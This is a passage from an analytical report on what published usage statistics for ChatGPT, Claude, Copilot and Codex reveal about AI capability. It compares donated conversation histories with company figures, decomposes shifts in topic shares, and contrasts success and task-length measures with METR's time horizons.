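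Rutgers' records begin months after practical guidance overtook writing, too late to test that decline. Another study has data going back to December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch. It shares its title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, with OpenAI's 2025 paper and uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant exported a complete ChatGPT history, and a program on the participant's own computer removed names and contact details before the upload. One of the two researchers works at Rutgers, so the outside evidence also comes from a small group of researchers.

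To allow comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's own topic prompt, though they labelled whole conversations instead of single messages. The results were close to Signals' figures for September 2026:

| Topic | Signals, September 2026 | Four countries, December 2022 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | 28.8% |
| Seeking information | About 20% | 22.0% |
| Writing | 21.4% | 21.5% |
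| Technical help | 4.6% | 8.5% |

Some of this agreement is accidental, because the study pools more than three years of conversations, while Signals' figures cover one month. The order in which uses changed is better evidence. In the donated histories, writing and technical help dominated at first, and writing briefly exceeded 40% in Brazil. By 2025, practical guidance and information-seeking had become the main uses. Signals shows the same sequence, so OpenAI's choice of messages does not explain the move away from writing.

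Both sets of results could still depend on OpenAI's choice of labels. The study used the same prompt and model as OpenAI, GPT-5-mini, so any systematic error in the labels would probably affect both. For this reason, the study also used a clustering program to find topics without a list. The program used a Google model to compare conversations, and a Claude model reviewed the topic names that an OpenAI model had drafted. It found large topics that OpenAI's broad categories hide. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and current affairs reached 7.0% in Nigeria. Signals counts translation as writing, so growth in Urdu translation could go unnoticed while writing as a whole kept falling.

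The published figures and the independent records disagree most clearly about work use. Signals shows it falling steeply since July 2024, but in the donated histories the split between work and other use has been "remarkably stable since mid-2024" in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Work's share fell substantially only in Brazil, from nearly half of conversations in early 2023 to about a fifth. Across all four countries, work made up 20.8% of conversations and coursework 19.6%.

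The study also complicates a claim OpenAI makes about its own data. In its August 2026 account of use around the world, OpenAI concluded that "AI is no longer just helping people find answers" but helping more people get things done. Among the donors, however, the share of conversations asking ChatGPT to carry out a task did not grow overall. The researchers compared 449 people's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations asking for information fell by 10.6 percentage points, and the share asking ChatGPT to carry out a task fell by 3.0 points. The share in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 points.

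These findings don't refute OpenAI. ChatGPT has gained so many users that the number of people getting things done with it must have grown, even if the share of such requests did not. The donors' records also end in February 2026, and the researchers defined expression somewhat differently from OpenAI. But the study does show that ChatGPT can gain users without its users delegating a larger share of what they bring to it. This matters for judging capability, because a rise in the share delegated is better evidence than a rise in users that people have found the model able to do more.

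### Different people or different categories?

The records could disagree because different people take part or because researchers define categories differently. Comparisons that change only one of these factors help separate the two explanations.

The four-country study differs from OpenAI's figures almost only in whose conversations it covers. Its donors were young, mostly men and often students or online gig workers, yet sorting their conversations into OpenAI's categories gave topic shares close to those for ChatGPT as a whole. Rutgers instead applied two sets of categories to the same panel. Health made up 10.2% of conversations when the classifier chose one main subject for each, and 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support. That 11.8-point gap is nearly as large as the fall in writing's share over 27 months of Signals data.

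Adding emotional support explains only part of the gap. It makes up a fifth of the broader group, or about 4.4 points, so health would still be near 18% without it. Much of the rest probably comes from conversations that touch on health but are mainly about something else, such as a request for a week of low-salt recipes. The four-country study shows a similar effect in Brazil, where the largest health cluster held 9.2% of conversations and a broader health theme held 17.3%.

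Category names can also mislead. Rutgers found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. More than half of these were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% were about society at large. A rise in "politics" could therefore mean that ChatGPT had become more useful for filling in benefit forms, or that an election was coming. How researchers define categories seems to affect measurements of topics more than who takes part does.

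Estimates of work use depend on both how the sources define their categories and whose use they measure. Rutgers treats work as one of 28 subjects. Health leads that list at 10.2%, so work must be lower. OpenAI separately classifies each message as work or not, and counts about a third as work. A nurse's question about a dose would probably count as health for Rutgers and as work for OpenAI. Copilot's users are mainly employees whose companies provide it, and 82% to 89% of its use is for work. Categories cannot explain why that share is so much higher than the share for ChatGPT's individual plans.

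The mix of donors is also a likelier reason than the choice of countries for why the donated histories show no general fall in work use. Rijo reports that the main shifts in Signals appear in most of the roughly 150 countries it covers, so the choice of four countries is unlikely to explain the difference. The donors include too few office workers, and only about a fifth of their use was for work, so it had less room to fall. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but researchers could do so by collecting histories from office workers in the same countries and running the same prompts on them.

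The number of people in a study also limits how small a change it can detect. Pakistan contributed 29,451 conversations but only 206 people. If every conversation were independent, the standard error of the 7.2% translation share would be √(0.072 × 0.928/29,451), or 0.15 percentage points. But some people translate constantly and others never do. If the translation share varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person gets equal weight, the standard error is about 20/√206, or 1.4 points. That is more than nine times as large, and a two-point rise in translation would be indistinguishable from chance.

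Under the same assumption, the Rutgers panel's standard error is 20/√65,689, or 0.08 points. The remaining concern is selection bias, which a larger sample would not fix. People who agree to share a year of conversations may ask about different things from people who refuse, especially on subjects they consider private.

Donated histories can also test how OpenAI assigns users to groups. OpenAI infers gender from first names, while the four-country donors stated their own. Men in the study asked for more technical help and women for more practical guidance and self-expression, the same general pattern OpenAI reports for India. However, none of the gender differences in OpenAI's topics remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

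### How far can outsiders check the companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in reporting wide and varied use, which supports the case that their products are valuable. Both also want to influence policy on AI and work. OpenAI (2026) introduced the Signals programme in a report labelled "Global affairs" and presented the data as a way to help governments and employers make decisions. OpenAI also sells advertising shown to users of its Free and Go plans, so growth in personal use may help its business even when it weakens ChatGPT's reputation as an office tool.

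The October 2026 release shows both this interest and how open data can limit its effect. OpenAI's announcement, titled *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work*, concentrated on the file about work activities. The title is fair, since work requests had spread over more activities and had almost certainly grown in number. But one of the 23 other files in the release showed that work had fallen from about half of all requests to less than a third. Rijo went through every file and reported the fall the next day. If OpenAI had published only its own account, readers would have had little reason to suspect the fall.

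*Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone reuse and adapt the Signals data with credit. OpenAI also publishes the full text of its classification prompts. The prompts may be even more useful than the percentages, because the four-country researchers used them to apply the same categories to conversations that OpenAI had not selected.

Readers can also test whether published percentages fit together. Let *w*, *c* and *p* be the shares of Claude's chat and Cowork conversations that are for work, coursework and personal use. Anthropic's figures for explanations and for documents imply

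9*w* + 20*c* + 25*p* = 17

20*w* + 21*c* + 6*p* = 15

*w* + *c* + *p* = 1.

The solution is about 44% work, 19% coursework and 37% personal use, give or take a few points because Anthropic rounds its figures. The personal share lies between Anthropic's separate figures for weekdays and weekends, as it should. A check like this can reveal careless or inconsistent reporting, but not a classifier that consistently mislabels coursework as work, because the percentages would still fit together.

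Outsiders would need to label the conversations themselves to find such errors, but the companies do not allow this, to protect privacy. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves. Its 2026 pilot gave outside groups control over the questions, but the groups still had to trust Anthropic's sampling and classifier.

Donated conversations reduce that dependence for ChatGPT but don't remove it. The four-country researchers acknowledge that they used an OpenAI model to classify the use of an OpenAI product, though they checked its labels against human ones. Rutgers publishes only totals, so other researchers cannot relabel its conversations. Neither project provides a check on the figures for Claude or Copilot. A study of conversations donated by Claude users, with a few thousand labelled by both people and Anthropic's classifier, would show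 whether software's declining share reflects what users ask for or how Anthropic counts it.

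## What besides better models makes a domain's share rise or fall?

A domain's share of usage can fall even as models get better at it. Technical help, the topic that includes programming, fell from 13.5% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026, while models became far better at programming. Something other than model quality pushed the share down, and similar forces act on every other domain.

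### Growth elsewhere

A topic loses share whenever the other topics together grow faster, even if its own use is growing. OpenAI's 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that work messages more than tripled, from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million in June 2025. Their share still fell from 47% to 27%, because other messages rose from 238 million to 1,911 million a day.

According to the paper, technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Multiplying those shares by the daily message totals for June of each year gives about 54 million and 131 million messages a day, so requests for technical help more than doubled. To keep its 12% share, technical help would have had to grow almost sixfold, to about 315 million messages a day.

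Dividing one topic's share by another's removes the effect of growth in other topics, such as image-making or small talk. In Signals, there were about 40 technical messages for every 100 writing messages in July 2024, and about 21 in September 2026. Technical help also fell from 18% to just over 10% of work messages in the 2025 paper, and Rijo reports that computer tasks have since fallen to 6.7% of Americans' work requests. Technical help has therefore grown slowly even compared with the other work people bring to ChatGPT.

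### Coding moved to other products

Programmers may have moved their work from ChatGPT to other tools. The 2025 paper suggested this, pointing to code-editing tools that use models through the API and to agents such as Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also described Codex as "likely shifting technical work toward coding agents". Signals leaves out Codex, so it no longer counts a programmer who switches to Codex from ChatGPT.

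Codex has grown fast. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026, over three times as many as before a new model came out in February. By June there were more than 5 million, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In October, 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) put the combined figure for Codex and ChatGPT Work above 40 million. That figure includes people other than programmers, because ChatGPT Work is an agent for general office work. Even in June, about a fifth of Codex users were knowledge workers outside software development.

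However, the timing suggests that Codex wasn't the main cause. Technical help's share had already dropped to around 5% by July 2025, and Fortune's figures imply that Codex still had only about half a million weekly users at the start of February 2026. Even if each of them would otherwise have sent ChatGPT 20 programming messages a day, those 10 million messages would be only 0.4% of ChatGPT's daily total in June 2025, while technical help lost about seven percentage points. Its share then barely changed during the months when Codex grew most, although the figures before and after July 2025 come from different releases.

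If programmers did leave ChatGPT, most must have moved to other tools, such as code editors that call a model through the API, or to other companies' products. Nobody has published figures that follow the same people from ChatGPT to these tools, so this explanation for the earlier fall is plausible but untested.

Anthropic's figures show the move more clearly because Anthropic samples both its chat product and its API, including traffic from Claude Code. Anthropic (2026) reported in the fifth edition of its index that coding was moving out of Claude.ai. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% in Claude.ai.

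The size of the fall is uncertain. If the 18% is a relative change, the share would have fallen from the 36% that Anthropic reported in September 2025 to about 30%. But the fifth edition gives 35% for Claude.ai, which would be a drop of only one point.

The API's gain is also hard to interpret, because Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller calls, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks. Suppose a developer used to fix a bug in one chat conversation, and Claude Code now makes thirty calls to fix a similar bug. Chat loses one coding conversation, and the API gains thirty coding records. Coding's share of API traffic could rise steeply even if developers were fixing the same number of bugs.

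Counting messages has the opposite effect. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The number of messages can drop this way without a better model. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, its mid-range class of model, it still rated Claude's autonomy 0.26 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale.

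Records outside the AI companies also show coding agents spreading. Anthropic notes that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Almost all of OpenAI's employees have moved from chatbots to agents, according to *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone tracking AI's progress in programming through chat records would miss most of this growth.

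### New users bring different tasks

As a product spreads, its newer users ask for different things. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, the tasks with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and managing versions of code. Anthropic found a similar pattern across places in September 2025. Coding tended to make up more of Claude's use where fewer people used Claude, and use was more varied where adoption was high. Coding can therefore lose share simply because Claude is becoming more popular.

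The same change can make the average request look easier while models are improving. Anthropic estimates a task's value from the hourly wage of American workers who do it. On Claude.ai, the average value fell from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, and the education needed to understand users' prompts fell from 12.2 years to 11.9. Anthropic released two new versions of Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, between the start of the first sample and the end of the second. It attributes the fall in value mostly to an increase in simple factual questions and to coding moving to the API.

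An analyst who knows which groups sent the messages can separate changes in their habits from changes in their relative size. Let *w*<sub>g</sub> be the share of all messages that group *g* sends, and *s*<sub>g</sub> the share of that group's messages that fall in the domain. The domain's overall share is *S* = Σ *w*<sub>g</sub>*s*<sub>g</sub>, and its change between two dates is

Δ*S* = Σ *w̄*<sub>g</sub> Δ*s*<sub>g</sub> + Σ *s̄*<sub>g</sub> Δ*w*<sub>g</sub>,

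where Δ means the change and a bar means the average of the first and last values. The first sum is the part within groups, and the second is the part between them.

Suppose a chatbot's users are either developers or everyone else, and both groups start using it more for coding:

| Group | Share of all messages | Share of the group's messages about coding |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 20% → 10% | 40% → 50% |
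| Everyone else | 80% → 90% | 2% → 3% |

If coding rises from 40% to 50% of developers' messages and from 2% to 3% of everyone else's, its share of all messages can still fall because developers send a smaller proportion of them. When developers go from 20% to 10% of all messages, coding's share falls from 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 2% = 9.6% to 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 3% = 7.7%. Using averages of the starting and ending values as weights, the increases within the two groups add 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.35 percentage points. The shift between groups contributes 45 × (−0.10) + 2.5 × 0.10 = −4.25 points, so the total change is −1.9 points.

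Using averages is a convention. If the first sum used the starting group sizes and the second used the final coding shares, the two parts would be +2.8 and −4.7. With the final group sizes and the starting coding shares, they would be +1.9 and −3.8. The signs are the same in every version here, but the choice can change them when the two parts are small.

OpenAI's 2025 paper compared work's share of ChatGPT use across cohorts of users, grouped by when they first used it. Later cohorts used it less for work than earlier ones, so their arrival lowered the overall share. But work's share also fell within each cohort, and the trend for the earliest users closely matched the trend for everyone. The paper attributed the fall primarily to changes within cohorts but did not quantify either effect.

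This differs from what Hicke and Tomlinson found for Bing Copilot, where newcomers accounted for most of the shift. Both the products and the methods differ. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individuals, whereas the ChatGPT data are grouped by cohort, and the mix of people sending messages within a cohort can change as people move between products. For example, if office workers who joined ChatGPT in 2023 move to accounts their employers manage, which OpenAI leaves out of its data, work's share of the 2023 cohort's messages will fall even if nobody uses ChatGPT less for work.

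The formula also works for groups of messages, so it can roughly separate the effect of growing non-work use from the decline of technical help within work and non-work messages. Technical help fell from 18% to about 10% of work messages. Its overall share fell from 12% to 5%, which implies that it also fell from about 6.7% to 3.2% of non-work messages. The shift towards non-work use then accounts for only about 1.8 of the seven points lost, or about a quarter, and the declines within the two groups account for the other 5.2. These figures are approximate because the paper's shares are rounded, and its work split is for June while its topic shares are for July.

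People outside OpenAI can make a similar split by age, because the Signals files described in OpenAI's data dictionary give each age group's share of the messages on each topic. Suppose technical help is 5% of all messages, and adults under 25 send 30% of the technical messages and 40% of messages overall. Technical help is then 0.30 × 5% / 0.40 = 3.75% of that group's messages. Repeating this calculation for each age group and month gives all the inputs to the formula.

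### Weekends, holidays and deadlines

The personal share of Claude's chat and Cowork conversations is almost 15 percentage points higher at weekends, and monthly figures do not fully average this out. If every day had the same number of conversations, a 31-day month with ten weekend days would have a personal share about half a point higher than a February with eight, a difference as large as the whole share of many work activities.

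The mix of coding work also changes at weekends. Within Claude Code, the largest falls are in backend architecture (the parts of a program that users don't see), fixing faults in APIs, and data storage. The largest increases are in designing AI agents, automated trading and games. A rise in game-making from a Tuesday to a Saturday is therefore not evidence that Claude has become better at it.

Tax conversations on Claude surged in April to eight times the daily average for May. The surge continued through the US filing deadline on 15 April and ended sharply the next day. Two days at eight times the usual level would raise the average for a 30-day month by 47%, even if the other 28 days were normal. A rise caused by a better model should continue after the deadline. The surest check is to compare the same dates in different years, but Anthropic began continuous sampling only in 2026, so it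 cannot do this for tax season until 2027.

The effect of school holidays is harder to isolate. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the drop in coursework to winter breaks, but also says that a rise in sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users.

Simple arithmetic shows how much each explanation could contribute to the rise in personal use. If the only change had been a drop in coursework conversations, personal use would have reached 38% and work use would have risen from 46% to 50%, but work use stayed at about 46%. In February, personal use made up 44% of conversations for the newest users and 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Even if a fifth of all conversations had shifted from year-old accounts to new ones, personal use would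 have risen by only about another 1.2 points.

That leaves almost three points of the rise unexplained. Existing users may have changed their habits, or February's newcomers may have been unusually casual. The two sampled weeks may also have been unusual in ways nobody recorded.

### Launches, prices and usage limits

When ChatGPT gained new image-generation features in spring 2025, multimedia's share of messages spiked in April and then fell back, but stayed higher than before. It rose again after another image release in April 2026, reaching 7.8% of messages according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Both releases increased use, but much of the 2025 spike was probably curiosity, so the lasting increase is better evidence of usefulness than the first weeks' figures.

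Coding launches are harder to interpret because companies often change several things at once. Fortune's figure for Codex in March 2026 followed the release of both a new model, GPT-5.3 Codex, and a desktop app that more than a million people downloaded. Some new users may have come for the better model and others for an app that was easier to use.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, it made other changes that could also have raised usage. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that use of OpenAI's agents grew 2.5-fold in a week. On the day of the release, OpenAI also added Codex to ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work. It then reset everyone's usage limits and continued to suspend its five-hour usage cap. The number of users passed 8 million within days, but that total included ChatGPT Work, while the 5 million reported in June covered only Codex.

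Limits can also change what people attempt with the same model. After the July release, OpenAI cut the amount of text Codex could take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger limit had caused unexpected billing problems. That would have made some jobs on large programs harder, even though the model had not become worse.

Competition can have similar effects. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, which let developers who had been reaching those limits do more. If coding uses up allowances faster than other tasks do, raising the limits would increase coding's share of usage across Anthropic's products, and it would look as if Claude had improved at coding that week.

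Companies could measure these effects by introducing changes separately. If Anthropic gave a random half of its subscribers the higher limit two weeks early, the difference in usage between the two halves would measure how much the old limit had reduced usage. Companies may well run such tests already, but their published usage figures do not include the results.

### Users get better with practice

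People also find new uses for a model that has not changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, so the number could never fall. Someone who tried coding only once, in November, would still count as having tried it in May.

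OpenAI's models also changed during those six months. The 2025 paper found that messages per user had grown within every cohort. It attributed the growth to both better models and users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities", but did not try to separate the two effects.

Anthropic avoided much of this difficulty by comparing users within a single week of February 2026, when they had access to largely the same models. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to use Claude for work. Claude also rated their conversations as successful about 5 percentage points more often.

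Long-standing users might succeed more often because they choose tasks at which Claude does better. Anthropic therefore compared newer and long-standing users within the same narrow tasks, such as corporate financial analysis, and the gap in success shrank to about 3 points. When it also accounted for model, type of use and country, the gap was about 4 points. Neither the choice of task nor the choice of model seems to explain most of the difference.

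Anthropic acknowledges that practice may not explain why long-standing users' success rate is 4 points higher. These users may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before February. Even if practice explains the whole gap, its effect on overall success is modest. If long-standing users went from half of all conversations to 70%, the overall success rate would rise by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points without any change in the model. The effect on which tasks people attempt could be larger, since the gap in work use was wider.

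Following several sign-up cohorts over time could help distinguish practice from better models. It can't fully separate steady trends, because time since sign-up is always today's date minus the sign-up date, but sudden changes are more informative. If people start using ChatGPT for coding because they have learned how, each cohort should start after a similar number of months, whereas if a release is the reason, old and new users should start in the same week. The Signals files that Rijo examined divide messages by country, age, first name, plan and US state, but not by sign-up date, so only OpenAI can run this test on its own users.

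## Which usage measures come closest to measuring capability?

A usage share counts requests regardless of the outcome. Newer statistics also describe whether each task succeeded, how long a person would have needed to do it, how much autonomy the AI had, and how much of the work was fixing problems. These measures are closer to capability, but most still change when people bring different tasks to the same model.

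### Signs that a task succeeded

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude read a million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and judge whether each task had succeeded. The success rate was 67% overall, 78% for help with everyday life and 61% for software development. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings against a researcher's on a small set of conversations it had permission to read because users had left feedback. Claude's ratings matched the researcher's better when Claude was asked a simple question about success rather than a more detailed one. Anthropic considers the ratings directionally accurate but not exact.

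Users' reactions are another sign of capability. For its 2025 paper on ChatGPT, OpenAI had a model read what the user wrote after each answer and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio of good to bad was more than 7 for self-expression, but only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. Tomlinson and colleagues looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Bing Copilot and found that people were happier with help in writing and research than in data analysis and visual design.

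These figures don't rank abilities, because faults are easier to notice in some topics than in others. Someone who pastes code into a program learns within seconds if it doesn't run, while someone who chats about a bad day rarely has reason to complain about the answer. A trend within one topic is more informative than a gap between topics, although people may start complaining about faults they used to tolerate once they expect more from the model.

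### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

Software work leaves better evidence than most conversations, because tests pass or fail. Anthropic's study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. It included only sessions in which a person gave Claude instructions, and left out automated runs and use through other companies' code editors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and labelled the kind of work, the user's expertise and the outcome. Anthropic then compared some labels with automatic logs, and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes.

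The study measures success in two ways. Judged success is the classifier's rating, based on the transcript, of whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. Verified success also requires at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit (a saved change to a project's code) that matches the work.

Hard evidence of success matters because models judge some kinds of work less reliably than others. METR published a new round of tests in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model's judgment of success is therefore probably least reliable for work that only an expert can assess.

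But verified success leaves out a lot of good work. A memo has no tests to pass, and a programmer may be satisfied without saying so or saving a commit. The rate would rise if more programmers asked Claude to run tests, even if the code got no better, and it would fall if more people used Claude Code for memos. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that this may partly be because managers are more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted.

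The user's expertise makes a large difference. Claude rated it on a five-point scale, based on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. This is expertise in the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert when specifying a bookkeeping script. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated software workers from everyone else:

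| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These rates describe a person and a model working together. If novices went from 10% to 30% of sessions, verified success would fall by about three percentage points even if the model did not change. The table may also exaggerate the effect of expertise, because Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript. A user may look like a novice because the session went badly and Claude repeatedly corrected them.

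Anthropic suggests watching whether the gap between novices and experts narrows, which could mean that models are starting to supply judgment that users now have to provide. As a sign of capability, this gap has an advantage over the overall success rate, because an influx of novices would not by itself change the gap.

### Fewer repairs and more valuable work

Between October and April, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Part of this fall reflects growth in other uses. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of sessions, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. This reduced the share left for all other uses, including fixing code, from about 76% to 59%. If fixing code had fallen by the same proportion, its share would have dropped to about 26%, which would account for roughly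 half of the fall.

Better models could explain the rest. Claude may write code that breaks less often, or catch its own mistakes before the session ends, so that users don't need another session to fix them. But the share of repairs would also fall if more people started new projects, since a new project has no old bugs. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic could track how often code written in one session needs repair within a set period, for example the next month.

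The work also became more valuable. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using job postings to calibrate the estimates. The average rose by 27% over the seven months. It rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so a shift to better-paid kinds of work doesn't explain the whole increase. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

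A higher price shows that people asked for more, but the results might have been poor. However, success rates in sessions that produced code also rose over those months, for software workers and for people in other occupations, even though more demanding work would normally lower them. The rise in both value and success is stronger evidence of better models than either would be alone, although users' growing skill and changes to Claude Code may have contributed.

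### How long are the tasks people delegate?

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI's researchers, estimates the size of the jobs people give to Codex. It compares individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff, but estimates task length only for individual customers, using a random 0.1% of accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. For each sampled request, the researchers had gpt-5-mini estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI. They told it to exclude waiting and the AI's own running time.

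Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of active users who made at least one request that would take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who made at least one request that would take eight hours or more rose about twelvefold, from 2.1% to 25.6%. The paper's abstract describes this second rise as nearly tenfold since the start of the year, which suggests that the January share was slightly higher than December's.

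People who make more requests have more chances to make a long one. If each request has a probability *q* of being that long, a user who makes *n* requests has a probability of

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

of making at least one. Suppose that all users are alike and *q* stays the same. To take the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%, each user would have to make ln(0.298)/ln(0.646), or about 2.8, times as many requests. The same calculation for the eight-hour share gives about 14 times as many. No single increase in activity fits both figures, so the mix of requests probably shifted towards long jobs. Real users differ from one another, which makes this a rough check.

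If a better model needs fewer corrections, people send fewer short follow-ups, and the average request gets longer even when nobody asks for a bigger job. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of work. Measuring the share of users who make at least one long request, instead of averaging over requests, avoids this problem.

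The hour estimates are uncertain. The researchers tested gpt-5-mini's estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. This shows that the model can distinguish easy problems from hard ones, but self-contained puzzles are a poor test of whether it can distinguish a six-hour office job from a ten-hour one. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

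A constant error would distort the trend less than an error that grows as agents improve. If gpt-5-mini always estimated twice the true time, the eight-hour threshold would really be a four-hour threshold, but the rise would still have happened. OpenAI notes that gpt-5-mini had access to Codex transcripts, so a newer agent that produces more work for the same request could make the request look larger.

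These figures also count requests whether or not Codex completed them. The 25.6% includes any user who tried one very large job in May, got nothing usable and gave up. OpenAI could test for this by counting how many people make another eight-hour request after seeing the result of their first. Repeated requests would be much better evidence that Codex can do the work.

### Why METR's tests give a different answer

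METR combines length and success in one number. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR (2026) describes a fixed suite of 228 tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

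*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is *h* × 0.25^(1/β). With *h* at five hours and β at 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of an hour and a quarter.

Anthropic's January report included a similar graph based on real use. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person, and the report compared success rates with average times for O\*NET tasks. In API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. It fell much more slowly on Claude.ai.

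| Setting | Length at 50% success | Who chooses the tasks | Help along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours | METR | None |
| Claude API | 3.5 hours | Customers | None within the sampled exchange |
| Claude.ai | About 19 hours, extrapolated | Users | Users can correct Claude |

Even Claude Opus 4.5, released just after Anthropic's November sample, had a horizon of only about five hours in METR's tests. The 19 hours on Claude.ai therefore do not mean that a model available in November 2025 could do 19 hours of work alone.

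Some of the difference arises because users tend not to bring Claude jobs they expect it to fail. Suppose Claude can do 40 out of 100 five-hour jobs. If users can partly tell which ones, they might bring 30 of those 40 and only 10 of the other 60. Claude would then succeed on 30 of the 40 jobs it receives, or 75%, while METR would assign all 100 and measure 40%.

Help from the user during a job has a similar effect, especially on long jobs. If a job has three steps and Claude gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the whole job 0.8³ = 51% of the time. If the user catches every failed step and Claude retries it once, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job 88%. Anthropic suggests this kind of feedback as a possible reason for the slow decline on Claude.ai.

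Users also stop early. Someone who wants ten hours of work may give up after Claude gets the first part wrong. If the transcript covers only that part, the classifier may record a failed one-hour task instead of a failed ten-hour task. This would lower the measured success rate for short tasks and raise it for long ones, making the curve flatter than it should be.

When the curve is nearly flat, a small error in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. The API's success rate fell by roughly three percentage points for each extra hour of human time, so if Claude rated success three points too high, the 3.5-hour horizon would be about an hour too long. The fitted line also puts success above 50% for any task shorter than 3.5 hours, even though the average API task took 1.7 hours and overall success was 49%. The line therefore can't represent every API request equally, so 3.5 hours is a poor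 guide to the typical request.

METR's horizons are uncertain, particularly for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and many of the human completion times for long tasks were guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so METR's trend is more reliable than its individual horizons.

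The time a task takes people isn't an even scale of its difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, after which difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If this also holds for the jobs people give Codex, growth in eight-hour requests is more informative about capability than growth at the 30-minute threshold.

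### Shorter horizons inside the companies

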